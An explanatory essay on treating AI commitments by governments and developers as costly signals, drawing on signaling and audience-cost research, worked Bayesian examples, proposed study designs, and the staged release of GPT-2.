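# AI commitments by governments and companies as costly signals, and whether they worked

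## What makes an AI commitment a costly signal?

A costly signal is a statement or action that places a greater burden on a sender who lacks the claimed intention than on one who has it. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain how people, firms and states convince one another of things that outsiders cannot check, such as a job applicant's ability or a government's willingness to fight. AI policy researchers now apply it to governments' and AI developers' commitments about their own conduct. These include pledges to test models before release, delayed launches, published accounts of a model's risks, and refusals to build or sell certain systems. Governments and companies have made such commitments since at least 2019. The companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models.

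Suppose a careful AI developer would hold back a dangerous model even at a loss, while a careless one would sell it. Both announce that safety comes first. The receiver, who may be a regulator, a customer or a rival government, hears identical announcements and cannot look inside either company. Game theorists call a sender's real character its type, and they call an announcement cheap talk if it costs the same whether or not the sender means it. A careless developer gains as much from cheap talk as a careful one does, so the receiver should expect to hear it from both.

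*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) concludes that corporate statements of ethics can work as signals only where the companies that make them also reliably act on them. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that militaries and companies that cannot tell whether a rival is a threat will cut more corners on safety, for fear that the rival will exploit or outcompete them.

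### Separating and pooling

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained when an action can reveal something the receiver cannot observe directly. The receiver in his model is an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. Applicants choose how much education to get, and Spence's critical assumption is that education costs the productive ones less, in effort as well as money. Without that difference, everyone would get the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

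His numerical example has workers who produce 1 and workers who produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everybody else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's wage by 1. Reaching it costs a less productive worker *y\**, which isn't worth it if *y\** is above 1. It costs a more productive worker only *y\**/2, which is worth it if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this model adds nothing to what a worker produces.

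The same reasoning applies to a delayed AI release. Suppose the receiver's trust is worth 50 to either type of developer. Waiting some months costs the careful developer 20, because it would have spent much of that time testing anyway. It costs the careless developer 90, because it was ready to ship and loses its whole head start. The careful developer therefore gains 30 by delaying, while the careless one would lose 40 and so releases at once. Because only the careful type delays, the signal separates the two types, and a receiver who observes a delay can infer that the developer is careful. This requires the value of trust to be above the careful sender's cost and below the careless sender's cost.

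If the careless developer's cost falls to 40, perhaps because a chip shortage would have held up most of the launch anyway, delaying leaves it 10 ahead, so it delays too. The two types then pool, meaning that they act alike. The careful developer still delays at a cost of 20, but the receiver no longer learns anything from the delay. A receiver that believed beforehand that six developers in ten were careful still believes so after watching all ten delay.

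Developers would keep paying for a delay even though it is uninformative, because one that released early would stand out as careless and lose the 50. This holds as long as the receiver is willing to deal with a company at six-in-ten odds. A more demanding receiver would turn away some of the companies that delay. Some careless companies would then stop imitating the careful ones, and the delay would become slightly informative again.

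Spence adds that education can be a signal for some jobs and useless for others, because its cost may depend on one ability but not another. Delay has the same weakness as a signal from AI companies. Waiting is easy for a company with plenty of cash or no competitor close behind, and neither has much to do with care. A receiver could therefore mistake evidence that a company is rich for evidence that it is safe.

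### Four ways to pay

Spence leaves reputation out because his job applicants are numerous and seldom in the market. Governments and large AI developers are few and deal with the same receivers repeatedly, so they have something to lose later. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) built this into a theory of how states signal. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize troops before a crisis peaks, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who sought ways in the 1950s to make American security commitments believable.

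Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. These two distinctions give four combinations, and Fearon had described two of them. Quek named the others installment costs and reducible costs.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What happens if it breaks its word |
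|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only on default | It suffers the penalty |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Nothing changes, since the money has gone either way |
| Installment cost | Later, once or in a stream | It still owes the rest, unless it can stop paying |
| Reducible cost | At the start | It loses the chance to recover part of what it paid |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI. Its case studies cover military AI, government promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price "if they back down" or fail to make good on a promise or threat. This definition fits tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well because a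 sender bears those whether or not it backs down. It also leaves out Spence's comparison between types, so readers have to check separately, for each of the report's examples, whether the signal would cost a careless sender more.

The report's examples of **tying hands** are unilateral statements of AI policy, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A sender that intends to keep its word expects no penalty, while a dishonest sender's expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer promises to test every model without intending to, and would lose 200 if exposed, as customers and staff left. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, its expected loss is 20, well below the 50 that trust is worth, so it will make the promise. If the chance is one in two, the expected loss is 100 and bluffing is no longer worthwhile.

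A testing pledge that nobody outside the company can check comes close to cheap talk, even if the company makes it publicly. Precise wording helps, because an audience can only punish a breach it can recognize. A vote for a resolution on AI is usually an even weaker signal, because few voters at home will know how their government voted, and fewer will hold the government to the text.

The report's examples of **sunk costs** are licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms and large investments in facilities for testing and evaluation. A testing facility costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, so any difference between them has to come from how they use it. A careful developer values the facility more because it wants to find faults in its models. The gap may be small, though, since both will use the equipment to make a better product.

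Licensing is more complicated because the government imposes the license but companies pay for the paperwork. A government that licenses its own industry may still face lobbying, lost support and slower growth, which a government indifferent to AI risk would be less likely to accept. A compulsory license doesn't show how careful a company is, because its careless competitors have to obtain one too.

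Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building it is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing it for decades is an installment cost. The report's corresponding AI examples are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. These are more promising than a testing facility. Chip accounting costs everyone roughly the same amount of money, but only a state planning a secret training run also risks inspectors finding it.

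The weakness of a signal sent in installments is that the sender may stop. Quek distinguishes installments that a sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of something too expensive to dismantle, from those it can end at will. Most verification schemes are of the second kind. Quek concludes that such a signal may also need a tied-hands commitment, such as a public promise to keep the inspectors in. Even without one, a government that shuts off its chip accounting gives some warning, because the people who were reading the accounts can see that they have stopped.

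**Reducible costs** are paid up front and can be partly recovered later. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the money if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. Building them therefore makes its threat to fight more believable. In AI, the report suggests investment in interpretable models, participation in the development of AI investment standards, and alternative design principles for AI systems. A careful developer recovers some of its spending on interpretability each time its engineers find a dangerous flaw before release. A developer that would release the model anyway recovers less, though interpretability also helps it find ordinary bugs. Standards work looks doubtful as a signal of care, since a careless company can recover its costs by steering the standard toward its own products.

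An escrow account would be a much clearer example of a costly signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses one for states, in which the sender hands over assets, gets them back if it honors the commitment, and forfeits them if it does not. With a deposit of 100, a sender that keeps its word loses only the temporary use of the money, worth, say, 5, while a sender that intends to cheat loses all 100. Patell and Guest concede that escrow is far from normal policy. Quek's survey experiments still give some reason to try it, since reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when they were small.

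Real commitments usually mix these mechanisms. A company might tie its hands by announcing that it will test every model, sink a cost by building a laboratory, and take on installment costs by paying its staff year after year. In Fearon's pure cases, where each mechanism works alone, leaders never bluff. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled troop mobilization as an act that both sinks costs and ties hands, and found that bluffing becomes possible. A large package of measures therefore doesn't guarantee sincerity, and a receiver does better to look for the part that would hurt a careless sender.

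### Reassurance is harder than threat

Most of the theory above grew out of the study of threats, where a state wants its opponent to believe that it will fight. AI commitments are mostly reassurances, meaning that the sender wants others to believe that it will not do something harmful. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares the two and concludes that reassurance is systematically more difficult.

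A state that really will fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, because it will never have to back down. A state that wants to reassure others usually has to give something up, even if it is sincere. The standard military examples are cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements and forgoing offensive weapons, each of which can leave a peaceful state more exposed to third parties. A careful AI developer that delays a release is in a similar position, because its competitors do not wait.

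This is the 20 in the example above, and it could easily be larger. Suppose the delay costs the careful developer 60 and the careless one 90, with trust still worth 50. Neither company then delays, and a receiver who takes the absence of a signal as proof of carelessness will misjudge the careful developer. Yoder adds that honest senders use weak signals when strong ones are too costly, and dishonest senders can copy the weak ones.

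Another difficulty is that people at home may punish a leader who retreats from a threat, but they have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival, especially if they gain from the breach. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. For a company, customers' reaction depends largely on which promise it breaks. They may well resent a leak of their data, but it is less clear that they would leave because the company released a better model sooner than promised.

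Patell and Guest consider the hardest case, in which the United States might gain such a lead in AI that it could get its way against any other country. They ask how it could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack first. In their model, the state sends a signal and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

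In an example with invented numbers, war costs each side 60, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state will accept a cost of up to 60 to send a signal that prevents the war. The aggressive state will accept up to 160, because it both avoids the war and gets to dominate. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. This reverses Spence's condition, and Patell and Guest find the same defect in installment costs.

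Tying hands works differently in their model. It can make a commitment succeed by changing the sender's incentives, even when both types pool and the commitment reveals nothing about the sender's type. Suppose the state would suffer a penalty of 120 if it exploited its advantage. Both types make the pledge, so the rival can't tell which one it faces. But domination is worth only 100, so even the aggressive state keeps its word, and the rival is safe. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs would be large enough to have this effect, since a state that far ahead might no longer need to care what others thought of it.

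Signaling models normally assume that a sender's type stays fixed, which is a problem for companies at least as much as for states. Governments change at elections, and leaders' aims can change while they are in office. A company can replace its chief executive or board, or take on investors with other priorities. Even if a commitment accurately showed that a company was careful one year, it may be weak evidence about the company that has to honor it three years later.

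### Profitable acts and unintended signals

An expensive act does not signal that a sender is careful if a careless sender would also do it for profit. The relevant cost is the net cost to the careless sender, after subtracting what it would gain even if nobody took the act as a signal. AI companies spend heavily to stop thieves from copying their models. That spending may well make the world safer, but a careless company would also protect its property. It would also run tests to keep its chatbot from insulting customers.

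Yoder gives the example of China's cooperation with US-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers could not tell from this cooperation whether China's aims were friendly, because it also spared China from containment while its economy grew, and a China with hostile aims would have wanted that just as much. Similarly, when an AI developer cooperates with regulators while it is small and vulnerable, its good behavior is real but does not show how it will act once it no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

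Receivers also draw conclusions from acts that nobody meant as messages. Spence remarks that a person getting an education need not think of it as signaling. Rosenstock points out that AI companies do not get to choose which of their visible actions others will treat as evidence of their ethics. Outsiders may pay more attention to whom a company fired than to the principles it published. Such unplanned evidence can be more useful to a receiver than a planned announcement because the company had no reason to stage it, but that advantage fades once companies learn what people are watching.

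The same act can also mean different things to different receivers. Employees may take a delayed launch as proof that their company is serious about safety, while investors suspect that the product does not work and a foreign government wonders what the company is holding back. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, or from firms in other countries. An official who thinks in terms of political embarrassment could overrate a pledge that a company considers a minor public relations expense, or overlook how much revenue a company gave up by quietly postponing a launch. Senders also misjudge their audiences. According to CSET, American statements in favor of democratic AI risked a rift with partners who do not share those values, and exposed the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

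## What evidence would show that a signal worked?

A commitment can work in three senses: the sender keeps it, its receivers believe it, or it changes what others do. Each sense needs its own evidence, because a commitment can succeed in one sense and fail in another.

A developer might promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If it runs the tests but publishes nothing, it has kept its promise, but a regulator may still suspect otherwise. If it skips the tests and nobody finds out, people go on believing a promise it has broken. Legislators might then put off a law they would otherwise have passed, so the promise would also have changed what others did. That is probably worse than an open breach, because the legislators would be acting on false information.

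Rivals' responses to a commitment also depend on more than whether they believe it. A company may be confident that a competitor's delay is sincere and use the extra months to overtake it. Another may dismiss a competitor's safety policy as publicity but still write its own because large customers have started asking for one. Anyone applying the third test therefore has to say beforehand whose behavior the commitment should change, and in which direction.

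Outsiders can sometimes check a firm's conduct directly to see whether it kept its word. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They read the companies' websites and technical documents, questioned the chatbots, and found a wide gap between what the companies said about responsible AI and what they did. A signal's effect on the receiver's beliefs is harder to study, because an evaluator needs to know both how much the evidence should have changed those beliefs and how much it did.

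### How much a receiver should learn from a kept promise

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a firm is committed to safety. Committed firms keep a given promise 90% of the time and break it the rest of the time through accident or bad management. How much the regulator learns from seeing the promise kept depends on how often uncommitted firms would keep it too.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms that look the same to the regulator, 40 are committed, and 36 of those keep the promise. If 60% of the uncommitted firms also keep it, that adds another 36. Half of the 72 firms that keep the promise are then committed, so seeing a firm keep it should raise the regulator's estimate that the firm is committed only from 40% to 50%. If just 10% of the uncommitted firms keep the promise, that adds six. Then 36 of the 42 firms that keep it are committed, and the estimate should rise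 to about 86%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same results. If *u* is the share of uncommitted firms that keep the promise, then:

P(committed, given that the firm kept its promise) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *u*)

When *u* is also 0.9, the answer is 40%, the same as the regulator's starting estimate. This is pooling, and a perfect record of compliance would not make the signal more informative.

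The same arithmetic applies to broken promises. In the case where 60% of uncommitted firms keep their word, four committed firms and 24 uncommitted ones break it, so a breach should lower the regulator's estimate that a firm is committed from 40% to about 14%. When a promise is easy to keep, a receiver therefore learns more from seeing it broken than from seeing it kept. If only 10% of uncommitted firms keep the promise, a breach lowers the estimate to about 7%.

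A firm could try to make up for easy promises by making many of them. Keeping three in a row would raise the estimate to 69% if each were a separate test of the firm's intentions, but they rarely are. A company may keep all three simply because it has a diligent legal department, in which case the second and third add little evidence to the first.

Whether a shift in belief matters depends on the decision the receiver faces. Patell and Guest note that a rival afraid of American AI might not need full reassurance, only enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. Similarly, the easy promise is enough if the regulator would let a firm test its own models at an estimate of 45% or more. If the regulator requires 60%, the promise raises its estimate but doesn't change its decision.

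### What experiments have found about belief

Real receivers don't carry out this calculation, so researchers have asked people to judge signals under controlled conditions. In December 2017, Quek tested the four mechanisms (sunk, tied-hands, installment and reducible costs) on 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one mechanism and a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

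| Mechanism | Mean credibility, no cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that every mechanism can raise credibility when the cost is high, but only reducible costs do so when it is low. Going from no cost to a high cost raised credibility by 1.84 points for reducible costs, 0.85 for sunk costs and 0.46 for tying hands, all statistically significant. The gain for installment costs was 0.35, which could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Quek counts them as effective because the high-cost threat scored significantly better than the low-cost one. This is weak support for installment costs, the mechanism that long-running verification of AI systems would depend on.

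Low-cost versions of the other three signals did no better than a costless threat. Their average scores were slightly lower, though not significantly. Fearon had suspected this, reasoning that a half-hearted signal shows that the sender is unwilling to send a full one. If AI commitments work similarly, a small donation to safety research may convince its audience no more than a press release would.

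In the first column, a threat that costs nothing is the same under all four mechanisms, yet its average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Describing the zero cost differently therefore changed the average score by up to 1.34 points, more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. Quek randomized the costs, so the comparisons within each row are sound, but the scores are a poor basis for ranking the mechanisms.

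People's survey answers can differ from their behavior. In experiments Quek published in 2016, participants played signaling games with something at stake, some online and some in a laboratory at MIT. Senders were more likely to sink a cost when Quek had assigned them high resolve, so a sunk cost was evidence of resolve. But receivers backed down equally often whether or not they saw the sender sink a cost. A costless threat alone deterred 51% of those who received one online and 56% of those who received one in the laboratory.

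Tying hands has a longer experimental record, mostly on whether citizens would impose the penalty that makes it work, known as audience costs. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using experiments in public opinion surveys, that citizens penalize leaders who make a foreign threat and then back down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people, who are the most likely to influence policy. Tomz's preliminary explanation is that citizens care about the international reputation of their country or leader. Party loyalty doesn't necessarily protect a leader from the penalty. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

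Tomz showed that the penalty exists. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that he had not compared its size with the political damage from going to war. A leader choosing between backing down and going to war needs to know both. They ran two large survey experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The objection applies equally to AI companies. Knowing that customers dislike a broken safety pledge is of little use without knowing whether their reaction would cost the company more than it would earn by launching early.

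Most AI pledges are also promises to refrain from something, whereas Tomz studied threats to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy et al., 2015) adapts Tomz's design to test whether citizens also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, as they should if they punish inconsistency as such. The experiments that Yoder collected suggest that the penalty for a broken assurance is weaker, so Tomz's results probably overstate the penalty for breaking an AI commitment.

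### Receivers who have already made up their minds

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied reassurance using the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. Two survey experiments on the American public tested whether costly signals from Iran would change people's view of its intentions. Those who needed reassurance least updated their views most. Those who were already suspicious discounted the signal, and the two groups ended up further apart than they started.

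Bayes' rule can show how this happens. Suppose two officials both think a committed firm would keep a certain promise 90% of the time. The first gives a firm a 70% chance of being committed and thinks uncommitted firms would keep the promise only 10% of the time. When the firm keeps it, this official's estimate rises to about 95%. The second starts at 20% and suspects that the promise is easy, so that uncommitted firms would keep it 80% of the time. This official's estimate rises only to 22%. Both calculated correctly, but the gap between them grows from 50 points to 73 because they disagree about how hard the promise would be for an uncommitted firm to keep.

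According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, together with the company's public warnings about AI, worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who arguably would have trusted its motives anyway. This is one writer's judgment, without survey data. But it suggests that a study of belief would most need to reach people who distrusted the company beforehand.

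Experiments on reassurance are scarce even outside AI. According to *Quick on the Draw*, most researchers have tested hostile signals, such as signals of resolve in a crisis. In one exception, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes had laboratory participants play a game in which two sides that may both be peaceful must decide whether to trust each other. Cooperative signals shifted behavior in the direction the theory predicts.

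A limited search found no experiment from 2024 to 2026 that tested whether pledges by AI companies or governments change anyone's beliefs. The existing evidence is mostly compliance studies and polls. In a poll by JUST Capital, which surveys Americans about corporate conduct, 55% of respondents said that a slowdown in AI would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of people who use AI every day. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the question did not ask them to judge a particular company that had slowed down. *Trust in AI* (2024), a literature review, warns that users may come to trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines.

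The missing experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe the same developer to every participant but randomly vary whether it makes a pledge, how much revenue it gives up, and whether an outsider checks compliance. They would then ask participants how likely they think the developer is to release a dangerous model.

### From survey respondents to officials and rival firms

Most of these participants were ordinary Americans, while the receivers of AI commitments include ministers, regulators and competing companies. Political leaders, at least, may judge signals in much the same way as the public. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the politicians thought a foreign state was, as they did for the public.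 The politicians' judgments varied a good deal, and the differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience.

Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each given to both political elites and members of the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This is fairly good reason to expect that a signal that persuades the public will influence officials in the same direction, though not necessarily as strongly.

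Two findings suggest that a signal will often have a weaker effect on real officials than in survey experiments. Officials rarely judge a signal alone, and *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information came in. A ministry that has settled on a view of an AI company may therefore not change it much, whatever the company does later. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) repeated several well-known survey experiments with richer background information and found weaker effects. An official reading about a real pledge has far more than a paragraph of detail, along with news coverage and lobbyists' opinions.

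Quek also removed a difficulty that receivers face in practice by telling participants exactly what the signal cost. Nobody outside an AI company knows what a three-month delay cost it, or whether the model was ready when the delay began. Such experiments therefore show how people respond to a known cost, and probably overstate how strongly they would respond to one they have to guess.

How people read a signal may also depend on their nationality. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) surveyed people in China and the United States and found that both groups could misread defensive acts as hostile, especially the Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective often made them favor escalation. Reassurance that works on Americans might not work on Chinese officials, who are among the main intended receivers of American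 AI commitments.

Applying these results to rival firms requires the largest extrapolation, because none of the experiments used companies as receivers. A competitor should be a better judge of cost than a member of the public, since its engineers can assess whether a safety test was serious and it may hire people who worked on the model. But it may care about when a model will ship and not about whether the delay was sincere. Evidence on companies would have to come from their release dates, budgets and policies after a competitor's announcement.

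Even the audience-cost results from surveys of citizens don't show whether leaders expect to be punished, and a penalty restrains a leader only if the leader expects it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024. The elites systematically misjudged what the public wanted. In a paired experiment, they also underestimated how much cues from international organizations sway public opinion. Leaders might therefore break an AI commitment because they wrongly think voters won't mind, or keep it because they fear a backlash that wouldn't happen.

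### Why real cases are hard to read

In an experiment, researchers can measure what people believe without the signal, because a comparison group never receives it. Real commitments have no such group, so researchers have to infer what would have happened without them. If a developer signs a pledge and then spends longer on testing, it might have done so anyway because its new model was harder to test. If three competitors publish similar policies the following year, they may be copying the first developer or preparing for a law that all of them expect. Researchers also have few cases to compare, because only a small number of companies develop frontier models.

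The problem gets worse when firms choose which commitments to make. A company that already tests its models loses nothing by promising to test them. It will get a perfect score for keeping the promise, even though the promise changed nothing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their pledges to the US government, and the high scorers tended to be early signatories. Signing early may have made them more careful, but it is at least as plausible that companies that were already careful, or already had large safety teams, were more willing to sign.

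Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of what they do secret. A full description of a test for biological weapons knowledge, for example, could help somebody build such weapons. One developer may therefore keep a commitment but get no credit because the evidence is secret, while another may cite the same reason to hide a breach.

Undetected breaches make a promise less informative to the receiver. In the earlier example, 90% of committed firms keep the hard promise, but only 10% of uncommitted firms do. If outsiders detect just half of all breaches, a committed firm has a clean public record 95% of the time and an uncommitted one 55% of the time. Seeing no breach should then raise the regulator's estimate that the firm is committed from 40% to about 54%, whereas proof that it had kept its promise would raise the estimate to 86%. Better inspection would add more to the value of this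 promise than stricter wording would.

Some promises are still untested. A developer that promises to withhold any model with a certain dangerous capability can keep that promise without effort until it builds such a model. Its record until then is as hard to interpret as the early Chinese cooperation that Yoder describes.

Suppose that firms have a profitable reason to break the hard promise in only one year out of five, and that every firm keeps it in the other four. If the regulator can't tell which kind of year it was, a year without a breach should raise its estimate from 40% to about 44%. If it learns that the firm had a profitable reason to break the promise and still kept it, the estimate should rise to 86%. Evidence that the firm was tempted, such as an internal forecast of lost sales or a competitor's launch in the same month, is therefore worth collecting alongside evidence that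 it complied.

Yoder describes another obstacle, which he calls ambiguity about issues. A receiver may see that a state has cooperated without knowing which of the state's aims the cooperation reflects. If an AI company refuses to sell a surveillance tool, the refusal might show convincingly that it cares about civil liberties but would reveal little about its willingness to delay a powerful model.

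### Studies that would give better answers

The most direct way to study belief is to ask receivers the same questions before and after a commitment. Some suitable questions already exist. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". The survey averaged the answers with those to two other questions, one of which was about whether developers can control their AI. For a study of signals, it would be better to analyze the answers separately, because a costly delay is much stronger evidence about a company's priorities than about its technical ability.

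Polling companies also collect the time series such a study needs. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) draws on daily polling in more than 40 countries, in which people rate how much they trust individual AI brands to do the right thing. Researchers could compare trust in a company that makes a commitment with trust in similar companies that don't, which would remove swings affecting the whole industry. Any changes are likely to be small, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant improvement in Americans' views of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025.

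Detecting a small change in trust requires a large sample. Morning Consult's survey of May 2026 had 1,048 American respondents. With two separate surveys of that size and trust near 40%, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about four points. With two separate groups of 50 officials, the margin would be roughly 19 points, enough to hide any plausible effect. Interviewing the same officials both times would help a great deal, as long as the first interviews took place before news of the commitment leaked.

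For the third test, researchers can compare early adopters of a commitment with late ones. They should compare how much each group changed, because comparing only their later behaviour would repeat the selection problem. Suppose early adopters published 70% of their safety tests before signing and 90% after, while companies that had not yet signed went from 40% to 55% over the same period. The gap afterwards is 35 percentage points, but it was already 30 points at the start. The early adopters improved by 20 points and the others by 15, so the commitment might explain the five-point difference.

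This method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if nobody had signed. It can also make a successful signal look like a failure. If the early adopters' example persuaded the others to publish more, the others' 15-point improvement is partly a result of the commitment, but the method subtracts all of it. To avoid this, researchers would need some companies that the signal didn't influence, perhaps in another country or industry, or records of why the late adopters changed their minds.

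Such records are the best evidence when they exist, and historians of the Cold War have used them. Quek draws on Soviet sources for what Nikita Khrushchev knew in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The American naval blockade does not seem to have persuaded him to back down at once. Shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement, he received three pieces of intelligence: US forces had gone on higher alert, an American journalist had let slip that an attack was near, and hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Readying hospitals is a reducible cost, because the preparation is useful if war comes. But the three reports arrived together, so even this unusually good record doesn't show how much each one influenced him.

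Archival evidence can also conflict with experimental results. Quek cites a study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs, the penalties leaders face for backing down, played a crucial role in any of them. Tomz's survey respondents did punish leaders for backing down, so the two findings together suggest that these penalties exist but seldom decide the outcome of a crisis.

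Internal government records can take decades to become public. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers, the most recent from 1988. Leaks and lawsuits can make AI companies' documents public much sooner, but the sample is skewed because people tend to leak what embarrasses a company. A memo showing that a competitor's pledge had convinced the company might never come out.

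Evidence on compliance is what researchers could improve most quickly, by deciding how to measure it before the results come in. When a company makes a pledge, they would write down what counts as keeping it, the deadline, who will judge, and what evidence the company must produce. Otherwise both the company and its critics can reinterpret a vague promise once they know what happened. The scoring rules should also separate breaches from missing evidence. If a company made ten promises and outsiders can confirm that it kept five and broke one, it kept between 50% and 90% of them, and a single score would hide that the other four are unconfirmed.

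The same document could include a forecast by independent experts, made before the deadline, of how likely a company that didn't care about safety would be to keep the same promise. That probability is *u* in the earlier formula. Collecting it in advance would stop people from deciding that a promise was easy only after a company they distrust has kept it.

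## Did the early signals from OpenAI and Anthropic work?

Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic did four things that people still cite as evidence that they are careful. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot, OpenAI published an account of GPT-4's risks, and OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to safety research. None clearly passed all three tests. The account of GPT-4's risks had the most visible influence on other companies, and the promise of computing power failed most plainly.

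### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but declined to publish it in full. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the plan for this staged release came from OpenAI's policy team, whose director, Jack Clark, made the public case for it. Dario Amodei led the researchers who built the model. Both men later co-founded Anthropic.

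OpenAI aimed this signal mainly at other AI researchers, who usually published their models in full. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and hoped those researchers would think about misuse before publishing.

The decision cost OpenAI little money, because it had no product to sell. But OpenAI lost goodwill among some machine learning researchers, who accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention and complained that journalists had tried the full model before scientists could examine it. The announcement also brought a lot of press coverage. A lab with no concern about misuse would have liked that coverage just as much, and may have gained more than it lost by withholding the model. This weakens the signal even if the critics were wrong about OpenAI's motives, because outsiders couldn't tell a worried lab from one that wanted headlines.

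Withholding GPT-2 didn't slow OpenAI's research either. In April 2019 its staff showed a larger version to Bill Gates, who had doubts about Microsoft investing in the company, and won him over. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The staged release was therefore evidence about how OpenAI would publish models, but it didn't indicate that OpenAI would build them more slowly.

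In a review after six months, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two computer scientists from Brown University published a copy of the full-size model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make. By holding back its own model, OpenAI had kept one of that size from the public for six months.

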